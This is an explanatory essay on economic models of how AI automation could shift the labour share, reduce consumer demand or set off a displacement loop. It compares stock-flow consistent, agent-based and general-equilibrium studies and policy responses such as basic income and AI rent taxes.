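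Workers might also spend a smaller share of their income. In Citrini's scenario, professionals who still have jobs spend less because they expect to lose theirs next. If workers in the example economy reduced their propensity to consume from 0.90 to 0.85, output would fall to about 85 instead of 88.

### Who does the spending in the United States?

Citrini's scenario depends on a small group of well-paid people doing much of the spending. In it, white-collar workers make up half of employment and account for about 75 percent of discretionary consumer spending.

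Estimates of the share of US consumer spending that comes from the tenth of Americans with the highest incomes differ by a factor of two. Moody's Analytics puts it at 45.8 percent for 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), while the government's household survey puts it at 22.9 percent for 2024.

Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that both figures have serious problems. Moody's uses data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each income group saves, then counts the rest of the group's income as spending, without observing spending itself. The government asks people what they spent, but its survey picks up less than 60 percent of the consumption in the national accounts. A government prototype that combines the survey with the national accounts puts the top tenth's share at 25.7 percent in 2023, almost the same as in 2000.

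The Moody's figure looks too high. Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, points out that the top tenth receives roughly 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers, and that people with high incomes save a larger share of their income. The top tenth's share of spending should then be below 37 percent, although some of them also spend out of wealth.

In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang adapt Moody's method to allow for taxes and estimate that the top fifth has accounted for 57 percent of consumption since 2020, up from 53 percent in the 1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) implies a share of about 39 percent. In that survey, the top fifth spends 56 percent of its pre-tax income and the middle fifth spends 88 percent.

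According to Chen, this concentration makes an AI shock worse. If the top fifth accounts for 59 percent of consumption and loses 10 percent of its income, total consumption falls by 5.9 percent. If its share is 39 percent, as in the survey, total consumption falls by 3.9 percent. Both calculations assume that well-paid households cut their spending by the same percentage as their income falls, which is doubtful for people who save a lot.

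Hoham and Yang find nearly the opposite. They simulate a rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 percent, a year without income growth, and a year in which assets earn nothing. When income and wealth are more concentrated, the labour-market shocks reduce consumption less and the asset shock reduces it more, because rich households rely more on investments than on wages. The differences are small, and the simulated labour-market shocks are mild and temporary, whereas Chen assumes that AI hits the best-paid workers hardest.

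The effect on spending therefore depends on which workers lose their jobs. A dollar of lost pay probably reduces a well-paid lawyer's spending by less than it reduces a clerk's. But lawyers have much more pay to lose, and permanently losing most of a salary would force even careful savers to cut back.

### Does the displacement loop run away?

So far the labour share has fallen once and stopped, but in Citrini's displacement loop it keeps falling. Companies lay off staff, those workers spend less, and companies that sell to consumers buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. CitriniResearch calls this a "feedback loop with no natural brake". It contrasts the loop with an ordinary recession, in which a fall in building eventually lowers interest rates and building picks up again.

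A loop can fade even if nothing interrupts it. What matters is its gain, which is the amount of wages displaced in one round divided by the amount displaced in the round before. If the gain is g and stays constant, the total is

total wages displaced = wages displaced in the first round / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. Suppose that firms in the example economy first displace 3 of the 60 they pay in wages.

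| Total wages displaced after | Gain 0.5 | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 rounds | 5.8 | 12.3 | 18.3 |
| 10 rounds | 6.0 | 19.5 | 47.8 |
| Eventually | 6 | 30 | all 60, in round 12 |

With a gain of 0.5, the loop doubles the original damage and then stops. With a gain of 0.9, it also stops, but only after eliminating half of all wages. If the gain is above 1, each round of cuts is larger than the last until no wages are left. SIM has a harmless loop of this kind between spending and wages, with a gain of 0.48 within each period.

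The gain of the displacement loop is the output lost per dollar of wages displaced, multiplied by the additional dollars of wages that firms replace with AI per dollar of lost sales. The second factor excludes ordinary layoffs by firms that have less work to do. The loop explodes if the gain is more than 1.

The closure determines the first part. The figures in the table are for small changes from the original year.

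| What investment does | Output lost per dollar of wages displaced | The loop explodes if, per dollar of lost sales, firms displace more than |
|---|---|---|
| Rises enough to keep output at 100 | $0 | no limit |
| Stays at 22 | $0.91 | $1.10 |
| Always equals 22% of output | $1.82 | $0.55 |

If investment stays at 22, output keeps falling only if firms respond to lost sales with an extraordinary amount of automation. A company that lost $10 million in sales would have to replace more than $11 million of wages with AI, in addition to the jobs it cut because it was producing less. In the original economy, $10 million in sales supports only $6 million of wages. If investment falls along with sales, the threshold is half as high. When investment or a government transfer keeps output at 100, firms may still automate to save money, but not in response to weak sales.

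The gain could briefly exceed 1 if many firms already had AI that could do their employees' work and were waiting for a reason to use it. The gain would then tend to decline. With investment at 22, the output lost per dollar of displaced wages falls from 91 cents to 80 cents once the labour share reaches 45 percent, because the multiplier is smaller.

Citrini's version of the loop assumes that falling sales squeeze margins, but total profits in the example economy rise from 40 to 48.4 when output falls to 88. The squeeze must therefore come from profits moving between firms, for example from restaurants and shops to AI suppliers. This is plausible, but the loop then depends on how much the firms losing profits can still automate, and a restaurant may be able to automate fewer jobs than a law firm can.

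However, firms can automate too much without being desperate. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs while rivals bear most of the lost demand, so firms keep automating even when they foresee the damage.

Whether lower sales encourage automation also depends on how firms pay for AI. Suppose a system costs $1 million to install and saves $10 per order. It pays for itself at 100,000 orders, so a company whose orders drop to 80,000 should not buy it. If the company instead pays a fee of less than $10 per order, the system saves money at any volume. Citrini's scenario assumes this second kind of cost, with firms paying for AI out of money they used to spend on staff. That is a good reply to the idea that firms would stop adopting AI in a recession because they lacked funds. It doesn't answer Flight's objection that heavy demand for computing could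 make AI more expensive than workers for some tasks.

### Do recessions speed up automation?

There is some evidence that losses of automatable jobs are concentrated around recessions. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a study by economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu of jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. The share of Americans working in such jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and 88 percent of the decline occurred during recessions or in the months just before or after them.

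This supports one step of the loop, because firms seem to replace workers when business is bad. But it doesn't show that the gain is above 1. The United States had three recessions in those years and recovered from all of them, with help from lower interest rates and public spending. Firms may also have used the recessions to make cuts they would have made a few years later anyway, in which case the recessions affected the timing of job losses more than the number.

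NPR adds that a downturn could leave businesses with less money to invest in AI. But fierce price competition could make AI cheaper for companies that want to replace workers, while keeping AI suppliers from earning the profits investors expect. If disappointed investors then caused a bust and a recession, both investors and workers could lose.

### Chen's three regimes

Chen's March 2026 paper examines when the loop explodes. In its model, AI reduces the labour share by displacing workers, while new tasks for people raise it again ("reinstatement" in the paper). Lost demand adds to displacement. The model has three regimes. In the first, new tasks outpace displacement. In the second, displacement outpaces new tasks but eventually stabilises. In the third, AI improves faster than some threshold and displacement explodes.

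To test for stability, the paper calculates λ, the rate at which a small disturbance to the labour share grows. If λ is negative, the disturbance fades. The printed formula is

λ = −(d × f′ − ρ′ + β × c)

Here d is how widely firms have adopted AI, f′ is how strongly better AI displaces workers, ρ′ is how strongly reinstatement responds, β is the strength of the demand feedback, and c is workers' propensity to consume.

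The paper's formula for λ contradicts its text. Under the formula, λ is negative only if displacement and demand feedback together exceed reinstatement, but the text says reinstatement must exceed the other two combined. The text's condition makes economic sense. The formula's doesn't, because it implies that the economy becomes more stable the more layoffs hurt demand.

This could be a sign error, but reversing the sign would not obviously fix the result. The paper sets β at 0.30 and c at 0.85, so the demand feedback alone is 0.255. Its two main reinstatement parameters are only 0.002 and 0.003. Unless ρ′ is far larger than those values imply, the corrected formula would make the loop explode even in the baseline scenario, which the paper describes as slow and manageable.

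The threshold is also inconsistent with the scenarios. With the paper's parameter values, the threshold is AI growth of about 0.44 a year. The scenario meant to illustrate the explosive regime has growth of 0.40, so it should not explode.

Chen also ran the model with 2,000 random combinations of parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14 percent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 percent, which Chen compares to the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade. But the 14 percent depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. In the model, the outcome depends mostly on how fast AI improves and how quickly new tasks appear, and neither is well known.

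In November 2026, a different paper, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), replaced Chen's model in the same entry on the preprint site arXiv. It examines how many job losses could be hidden in studies that found no clear effect of AI on employment, and does not model a loop. American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. Under the paper's main assumptions, the employment data can't rule out that all of this saved time has already turned into lower employment.

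In the example economy, a loss of 1.4 to 2.2 percent of wages would make the first round about 0.8 to 1.3. A gain of 0.5 would double that to between 1.7 and 2.6, still a small part of the fall in the wage share from 60 to 45 percent. A gain above 1 would eventually turn even this small first round into a collapse, but neither paper measures the gain from data.

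## What have stock-flow consistent models of automation found?

Full models of automation simulate an economy over decades, some with thousands of separate households. As in the example economy, whether automation can cause a slump depends largely on the closure.

### Robots, AI and a foreign owner

Leonard Wossnig's model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* has four sectors (households, firms, a government and the rest of the world) and simulates 2,000 households individually over 600 periods. It has no banks. Shares are always worth exactly as much as the capital behind them, so the model cannot simulate a stock market crash.

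In Wossnig's model, half of the workers do routine work alongside robots, and the other half do cognitive work alongside AI computing equipment. Machines do half of the tasks in each group at first. The robots' share gradually rises to about 95 percent. AI's share starts rising later but grows faster, reaching about 99 percent. Wossnig sets this timetable in advance, so the model can show what automation would lead to but not how likely this timetable is.

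Robots and computing equipment earn an ordinary competitive return, which shrinks towards zero as firms accumulate more of them. The lasting gain is what Wossnig calls the AI rent, the amount the AI's owner charges above the cost of providing it. He sets the rent at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13 percent of output, as an illustrative figure for a mature market rather than an estimate. In the main case, the owner is foreign and local firms pay the rent as a tax-deductible licence fee.

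The next table compares taxes in this economy. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally households own wealth. It ranges from 0, if all households own the same amount, to 1, if one household owns everything.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of the capital stock | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent untaxed | 0 | 69% | 0.54 |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% | 0.54 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% | 0.54 |
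| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.51 |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% | 0.53 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the robot tax because the rates differ. Dividing revenue by the rate gives a tax base of about 10 percent of output for robot income, 37 percent for AI revenue and 13 percent for the licence fee. Even per unit of revenue, though, the robot tax reduces foreign ownership least, by about 3 points for each 1 percent of output raised, compared with 5 for the AI levy and 7 for the licence-fee tax. The licence-fee tax probably does best because the foreign owner bears all of it, while the AI levy also falls on income from computing equipment that residents partly own.

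These figures assume the owner doesn't react to taxes. If the owner deploys less AI when taxes rise, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, although revenue as a share of output barely changes. If the owner can book the licence fee in a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of taxes drops from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 percent. Competition could also eliminate the rent. Foreign ownership would then fall towards zero, but the government would have no rent to tax.

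Citrini's scenario is set in the United States, where many of the AI companies' owners live. When Wossnig makes the owner domestic, foreigners no longer buy up the capital stock, but the wealth Gini rises from 0.54 to 0.60. A 5 percent wealth tax, which the government can collect because the owner lives in the country, brings it back to about 0.54.

### Where the licence fee goes

The figure of 69 percent depends on the assumption, in the main version of the model, that there is no trade in goods. A foreign company that receives 13 percent of a country's output every year must use the money to buy either the country's goods or claims on the country, such as shares. Without trade in goods, the company can only buy claims, so it gradually acquires most of the capital stock.

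Wossnig also tests a version with trade, in which the central assumption is that the owner takes half of the rent as goods. If the owner instead takes the whole rent as goods, it ends up with none of the capital stock. Output then settles at roughly 70 to 75 percent of its level without trade, because those goods are no longer available for investment.

The effect on output is the opposite if demand determines output. Suppose 13 percent of output in the example economy used to go to local owners as profit and now goes, untaxed, to a foreign company as rent. Investment and government purchases stay at 22 each. If the company spends the rent on existing shares and the sellers don't spend the proceeds, output falls from 100 to about 91, because buying existing shares adds no demand for output. If the company spends all the rent on the country's exports, demand could support an output of about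 125, which is probably more than the economy could produce. Taking the rent as goods therefore reduces output in Wossnig's economy, where those goods would have become machines, but raises it in an economy where weak demand limits output.

### Unemployment without lost sales

Households in Wossnig's model consume 85 percent of income from work and 35 percent of income from capital. This difference of 50 cents per dollar is the same as in the example economy, but a lower labour share does not cause a recession in Wossnig's model because investment always makes up for the lost consumption. As the economy automates, its capital stock grows from about 2.9 years of output to between 8 and 10 years.

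The model can produce high unemployment, but not the loss of sales that would normally come with it. If new tasks for people offset much of the automation, unemployment settles between 10 and 20 percent. Without new tasks, it can approach half the workforce. In both cases, the model calculates total wages, then divides them among the people who still have jobs. For example, if 100 workers earn 60 between them and 15 lose their jobs, the other 85 share the same 60, and average pay rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. The layoffs change neither total wages nor output.

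The unemployment rate is also the model's least certain result. It varies by more than 20 percentage points depending on the share of displacement that results in lost jobs instead of lower pay, and Wossnig says this share is the parameter with the weakest evidence.

In the model, the capital stock returns to its steady state after any disturbance, closing 2 to 11 percent of the gap each period. This result does not test the displacement loop, because weak sales never reduce investment in the model.

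### Which governments run out of money?

Public debt can explode even though private demand can't collapse. Wossnig shows this in a simpler version of the model, with one kind of capital and no AI rent. Two of the governments he simulates pay a basic income and have running costs of 10 percent of output, but tax income at only 15 percent. Both end up with debts of about 420 times annual output.

At the model's interest rate of 2 percent, annual interest on a debt of that size would be 8.4 times GDP. No lender would let a government borrow that much. The figure shows that the policy can't continue, but it isn't a meaningful forecast.

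With an income tax of 30 percent, by contrast, a government that pays a basic income builds up a fund worth roughly five to seven times annual output. The results differ so much because the interest rate is above the economy's growth rate, so early deficits compound. A government with a lasting surplus uses it to buy shares. Over 600 periods, a moderate difference in tax rates determines whether the government is ruined or owns most of the country's capital.

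In the same experiments, taxing wealth reduces inequality more than taxing income. A 1 percent annual wealth tax lowers the wealth Gini from 0.63 to 0.19, and a 2 percent tax lowers it to 0.15, while the income tax with a basic income lowers it only to 0.58. A real wealth tax would probably achieve less, because in the model the government takes shares at their book value and no owner has to sell at a bad price to pay the tax.

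### When demand determines output

*Income inequality and macroeconomic instability* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2014) presents a model in which demand determines output and households can borrow. The model tracks how income is divided both between wages and profits and among individual households.

The two economists later added labour-saving technology to their model. In the extended version, firms always have spare capacity, and heavily indebted households cut back their consumption. Unemployment caused by technology could then destabilise the whole economy, and a higher profit share worsened the damage from inequality. Public debt never grew without limit in these simulations because the economy collapsed first. In Wossnig's model, by contrast, government debt does grow without limit, while the economy stays healthy.

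The extended model treats all firms as one, so it can't show profits moving from restaurants to AI suppliers. It also leaves out the cost of developing new technology, on the grounds that one firm's research spending is another firm's revenue. That is correct for total profits, but the omission also excludes any investment boom the new technology might set off.

A demand-led model can also produce a much better result. In *Three Essays in Agent-Based Macroeconomics*, Fierro simulates low-, middle- and high-skilled workers, manufacturers, machine makers, service firms, banks, a government and a central bank. Partway through the simulation, machine makers switch to a new machine that needs fewer workers.

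| Workers needed per 100 machines | Old machine | New machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 4.4 | 3.5 | −19% |
| Middle-skilled | 6.6 | 5.6 | −16% |
| High-skilled | 1.5 | 1.4 | −5% |
| Total | 12.5 | 10.5 | −16% |

Unemployment, which is about 4 percent without the new machine, rises briefly and then falls below that level. Lower production costs make manufactured goods cheaper, so wages buy more. High-skilled workers gain most, and by assumption they spend a larger share of their money on personal services. Service firms then hire more people, about 68 percent of them low-skilled. The shares of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs grow while the share of middle-skilled jobs shrinks, which economists call job polarisation.

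The fall in unemployment depends on how firms set prices. They add a percentage mark-up to their wage cost per unit, and change it only when sales differ from what they expected. Suppose a worker earns 120 a day and makes 10 units. The wage cost is 12 per unit, and a mark-up of two-thirds gives a price of 20. If a new machine lets the worker make 20 units a day, the wage cost drops to 6 per unit and the price to 10. Wages stay at 60 percent of sales, and a day's pay buys 12 units instead of 6.

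With this pricing rule, saving labour does not by itself lower the labour share, so the model hardly tests Citrini's scenario, in which firms keep the savings as profit. Fierro warns that the unemployment result follows directly from the pricing rule, which may not be realistic, and that this version of the model is probably not well suited to studying technological unemployment.

The published version, *Automation, Job Polarisation, and Structural Change* (Fierro, Caiani and Russo, 2022), models technical change as a result of what happens in the economy instead of a single sudden event. Automation again leads to job polarisation. A minimum wage slows the shift of jobs from manufacturing to services, but it also speeds up automation and raises productivity.

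In a related simulation by Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, new technologies destroy some jobs while new industries create others. Whether the new jobs make up for the lost ones depends partly on whether income gains are spread fairly and steadily. The model comes from a different family and isn't presented as stock-flow consistent, but the result fits the arithmetic of the example economy.

### A basic income with two kinds of funding

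If a lower labour share reduces demand, a government could respond with payments to households. *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income* (Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, 2017) uses the Levy Institute's model of the United States to simulate such a payment, $1,000 a month to every adult, although the study isn't about automation.

When the government borrowed to fund the payment, GDP was 12.56 percent larger after eight years than it would have been without the payment. Growth then returned to normal, but output stayed permanently higher. When the government raised taxes on households to cover the cost, GDP did not change, because the standard model has a single household sector and the tax took back exactly what the payment had provided.

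When the economists then assumed that poorer households spend more of each extra dollar than richer ones, the tax-funded payment raised GDP too. The tax-funded transfer in the example economy worked for the same reason, and it would have no effect if workers and owners both spent 70 percent of their income.

The gains depend on demand determining output. The study assumes that the economy has plenty of unused capacity and that people do not work less when they receive the payment. Unemployment was only about 4 percent in late 2026, so a deficit of this size would now probably raise prices as well as output. The assumption of unused capacity would be more reasonable in a slump like the one Citrini describes, when many more workers would be idle.

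### An Australian model without money

*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) presents some of the gloomiest figures. It uses system dynamics, which also models stocks and flows, although these need not be amounts of money. The model's four stocks are the population, the number of people who are unemployed or want more hours, the rate at which people fall into that group, and capital per worker.

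Australian capital per worker has grown by about 1.8 percent a year. The table shows what happens by mid-2050 if AI makes it grow faster. All figures are medians, relative to a scenario where growth stays at 1.8 percent. The consumption index is disposable income per person, adjusted for the lower prices that AI brings.

| Growth of capital per worker | People without enough work | Disposable income per person | Consumption index |
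|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | +37% | −13% | −8% |
| 7% a year | +98% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% a year | +137% | −32% | −28% |

They also estimate that if AI replaced about a quarter of current work, the economy would have to create jobs at no less than 10.8 times the present rate to keep the consumption index from falling below its baseline over 20 years.

The model leaves out several payments that could change these results. With growth of 7 percent a year, capital per worker would be about six times as high after 27 years. Someone would have to buy that equipment, and its makers would earn income, but the model includes no investment spending. It also has no debts, so it doesn't show who finances the equipment. New jobs can come from government stimulus, but the model doesn't include the stimulus in any budget.

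Occhipinti and colleagues also leave out profits. In the example economy, a 26 percent fall in after-tax income would be a loss of about 21 out of 80. If output stayed at 100 and taxes at 20, somebody else would have to receive that 21, perhaps firms that kept their profits or foreign AI companies. If nobody received it, output must have fallen by about a quarter. Occhipinti and colleagues do not track output, so we can't tell which of these their scenario describes.

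The paper warns of a self-reinforcing cycle of recessionary pressures, but its equations do not contain one because lower consumption never causes further layoffs. Capital per worker determines how many people lack work, which determines income and consumption. Adding a link from consumption to layoffs would worsen the modelled outcomes, but adding profits and investment would improve them, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

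### The findings by closure

| What adjusts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | No shortage of demand, but large shifts in who owns the capital |
| Output, while household debt reduces spending | Carvalho and Di Guilmi, extended model | Automation can destabilise the economy |
| Output, while prices follow wage costs | Fierro | Unemployment rises briefly, then falls |
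| Output, with no automation | Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza | A borrowed basic income raises GDP; a tax-funded one does so only if its recipients spend more than the taxpayers |
| Nothing, because the accounts are incomplete | Occhipinti and colleagues | Income falls, but the model doesn't show where it goes |

A demand-led closure makes a collapse possible but doesn't ensure one. The two demand-led models of automation reach opposite conclusions, and this seems to be mainly because they treat household debt and prices differently. An economy in which firms keep their savings and households are already in debt is much closer to Citrini's scenario than the economy Fierro simulates is.

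Some of Wossnig's results should hold under either closure. A tax on robots can't collect anything from a licence fee, whatever determines output. In his model, paying the tax revenue out to residents reduces inequality, while saving it builds up a public fund, but if demand determined output, the choice would also affect jobs. In the version of the example economy where the foreign company buys shares and output falls to 91, a 30 percent tax on the rent would bring output back to about 98.5 if the government gave the money to workers. If the government put the money in a fund that bought existing shares, output would stay at 91.

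## How do general-equilibrium models treat a shortage of demand?

In a general-equilibrium model, households and firms do the best they can for themselves, and prices, wages and interest rates adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The simplest version therefore has no shortage of demand. To produce one, economists have to add a friction, something that stops a price or a payment from adjusting, and their choice of friction largely determines what form the shortage takes.

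### Why the simplest model never lacks buyers

The economist Brian Albrecht gives the basic argument in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to Citrini. If the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, capital owners receive the difference. They consume some of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment.

Albrecht is right that somebody receives the income, but the accounts don't show why firms would want to invest more. In the simplest model, they invest more because interest rates fall. When the labour share in the example economy falls to 45 percent, households want to save 6 more than firms and the government want to borrow. This pushes interest rates down, so firms take on projects that weren't worth the cost before, and owners consume more because saving pays less. If firms invest 4 more and owners consume 2 more, output stays at 100.

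Many growth models go further and assume a single household that lives forever and owns everything. If its wages drop from 60 to 45 and its profits rise from 40 to 55, its income is still 100 and it has no reason to spend less. It plans its spending with what economists call the Euler equation, which in a common form is

next year's consumption / this year's consumption = β × (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate after inflation and β measures patience. With β at 0.96 and r at about 4.2 percent, consumption is the same in both years. If r falls to 2 percent, the household shifts spending towards the present, so next year's consumption is 2 percent below this year's.

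Gries and Naudé point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (2018) that standard growth theory rules out a lack of demand by combining this equation with Say's Law, the idea that supply creates its own demand. Kotlikoff illustrates the law in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each has something to trade for the other's product, but if neither is sure the other will buy, both may give up and pick berries instead.

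Debt and money hardly matter in this simplest model, because its single household has no one else to borrow from and extra money only raises prices. A stock-flow consistent model in which investment adjusts, such as Wossnig's, has no shortage of demand either.

### *Robots Are Us* and the shrinking capital stock

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, replaces the immortal household with generations that work when young, live on their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children.

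The economy produces "corn", which stands for goods that firms make with machines and code, and "prayers", which stand for services that only people can provide, such as therapy. Some workers can either write code or provide services. When an advance makes code last longer, firms first hire more coders, so wages rise and young people save more. But old code then piles up, and new coders have to compete with it. Kotlikoff gives the example of chess, where nobody has needed a better program to beat humans since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Coders then move back into services, where they push wages down too.

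In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas reports a simulation in which young people save 20 percent and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from 0 to 70 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Wages end up 25 percent lower and the capital stock 65 percent lower. With a saving rate of 85 percent, the same advance leaves people permanently better off.

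Suppose young workers earn 100, save 20 and use the savings to buy retirees' machines. If wages fall to 75, they save only 15 and can't afford all the machines. Retirees stop replacing the machines they can't sell and spend the money on their own consumption. All output still has a buyer, but the next generation starts with fewer machines. In the simulation, capital falls much more than wages do, probably because young people also have to buy the durable code from retirees.

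Kotlikoff confusingly describes this as demand limiting supply. He means young people's demand for capital to own in old age.

*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda) finds that more productive robots can reduce total output after a generation, because they lower the wages of the workers they compete with.

Imas notes that an immortal household would correct the problem, because scarce capital earns a higher return, which encourages saving. Young workers who save a fixed share of low wages don't save more when the return rises. But each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, so pension funds and governments would have a long time to react.

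### Too few buyers or too little capital?

Output can fall because firms lack customers or because they lack machines, and the two problems have nearly opposite symptoms.

| | Shortage of demand | Shortage of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Some stand idle | All are in use |
| Interest rate that would clear markets | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of more saving | Output falls further | Output eventually rises |
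| Who should receive extra income | People who will spend it | People who will save it |

A demand-led stock-flow consistent model would show output rising where *Robots Are Us* shows it falling. If workers in the example economy spent 95 percent of their after-tax income instead of 90, output would rise from 100 to about 106, because nothing in that economy limits production. To reproduce the decline in *Robots Are Us*, a modeller would need separate columns for young and old households and a rule that limits output to what the capital stock can produce. The decline depends on which generation owns the capital and code, not on money or on anyone falling into debt.

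Imas suggests that spreading the ownership of capital would help with both problems. A public investment fund that pays dividends to everyone would give people money to spend and an asset they couldn't sell.

### Owners who already have enough

Imas's own model is about a lack of buyers. He introduces it with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

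In the mathematical version,

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

where baseline consumption is what people buy regardless of their current income. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60 percent, the average is 62 cents. Baseline consumption is 38, so output is 38 / 0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The average propensity to consume drops to 23.5 cents. Because people already have most of what they want, lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40, and output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

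Imas thinks growth probably won't turn negative, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. In his model, this depends on how much more people buy as prices fall. The table uses his formula and propensities to consume.

| Baseline consumption after AI | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38, no change | 60% |
| 40, as in Imas's example | 57% |
| 54, the same money spent at 30% lower prices | 37% |
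| 76, double the original | 6% |

So in his own example, a drop of three percentage points is enough to reduce output. Imas's other reasons for doubt are stronger. People have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel, and governments would probably act before output shrank. One reader pointed out that somebody has to make the automatic coconut harvester, so some wages would continue.

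The basic model has no investment. Imas acknowledges that without frictions, interest rates would fall until investment absorbed the extra saving. He therefore adds a version with a floor under interest rates, in which investment starts at 15 percent of output. After AI, keeping output at 100 would require investment of more than 50. Output instead falls to about 37. The capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion because firms don't replace machines they aren't using, so the shortage of demand also leads to a shortage of capital.

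A stock-flow consistent model with the same spending rules would also give an output of 52 at first, but it would have to show who pays for baseline consumption. Suppose half of the 40 is workers' consumption. With output at 52 and a labour share of 5 percent, workers earn 2.6 a year and spend about 22, so they must borrow nearly 20 a year from owners. Within three years they would owe more than a year's output. If owners then stopped lending and workers lost their baseline consumption, output would fall to about 26. Imas's formula doesn't include debt, so it can't show this second fall.

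### An early growth model with too few buyers

When Gries and Naudé published their paper, few growth models included AI, and they knew of none in which weak demand could limit AI's effects. Instead of modelling a single household, they assumed that workers consume all their wages, while investors and the suppliers of AI consume nothing. Investment in their model depends on how many new products reach the market, so extra saving doesn't raise it.

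Output then has to equal investment divided by the share of income that isn't wages. With investment of 40 and a labour share of 60 percent, output is 40 / 0.40 = 100. If the labour share falls to 55 percent and investment stays at 40, output is 40 / 0.45, or about 89.

In the full model, investment can also fall, because fewer new products succeed when sales are weak. AI raises the amount firms could produce, but if it replaces labour easily, it lowers the share of that output they can sell. GDP usually still grows faster than it would without AI, but a permanent lack of buyers keeps it from growing as fast as it could. If AI and labour are almost perfect substitutes, GDP may shrink.

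A demand-led stock-flow consistent model would give a similar result, because it too separates investment from saving. Gries and Naudé also include some debt. Entrepreneurs borrow to launch each new product, and the investors who lend to them receive the profits. But the model has no money, and nobody receives income from the output that firms use up on promotion to find customers. In the national accounts, an advertising agency would record this spending as revenue.

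The assumption that owners consume nothing is also extreme. Swedish households spent 40 to 60 percent of their dividends. In the simple example, output would fall less if owners spent even a small part of their extra income.

### Rigid wages and the central bank

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study what a central bank could do. In their main simulation, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent as firms automate more tasks, and the output the economy can produce at full employment eventually rises by 10 percent. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Money wages adjust slowly.

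The result depends on monetary policy. The table sets initial output at 100 and shows the economy after it has adjusted.

| | Before AI | Central bank holds the real interest rate fixed | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Wages | 60 | 53 | 62.7 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |

The figure of 93 follows from the profits equation. This version has no government budget and workers save nothing, so income from capital must equal investment plus owners' consumption. If the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) doesn't change, that sum stays at 40. Automation gives firms more uses for machines, but weak sales give them less reason to buy any, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Capital income of 40 must now be 43 percent of output, so output is 40 / 0.43, or 93. Because capital income hasn't changed, workers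 bear the whole loss.

A stock-flow consistent model with the same spending rules would give the same result, although Fornaro and Wolf derive those rules from what households and firms want.

If the central bank maintains full employment, the economy booms instead. Investment drives the boom at first, while workers' consumption drops. As firms install more machines, output rises enough to leave workers better off than before, even though they receive a smaller share of it.

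The boom begins with inflation, even though higher productivity usually lowers costs. The machines take years to build, but firms need less labour from the start, so real wages have to fall for everyone to stay employed. Suppose the labour share drops at once from 60 to 57 percent while output rises by only 1 percent. Total real wages then fall from 60 to about 57.6, or 4 percent. If money wages don't move, prices have to rise by about 4 percent. A central bank that allowed no inflation would have to keep interest rates high in the early years and accept unemployment.

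The interest rate that would maintain full employment rises at first, but after the investment boom it falls below its starting point because workers receive a smaller share of income. In one simulation, bonds initially pay about 0.5 percent, so the central bank can cut rates only slightly before it reaches zero and can do no more. Output then stays below what the economy could produce and investment weakens, so a lack of demand again reduces the capital stock.

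The early boom looks somewhat like 2026. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, finds that AI's effects on demand are already large, mainly through investment, while its effects on supply remain uncertain. One would expect this even if AI never reduced the labour share, so it doesn't show that a slump will follow.

Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidising employment and taxing owners to pay for it. Under their formula, a subsidy of 5 percent of the wage bill would raise workers' share of income from 57 back to 60 percent. The subsidy also lowers firms' labour costs, so it reduces inflation as well as supporting spending. At full employment, however, the extra consumption leads the central bank to raise interest rates, and investment falls.

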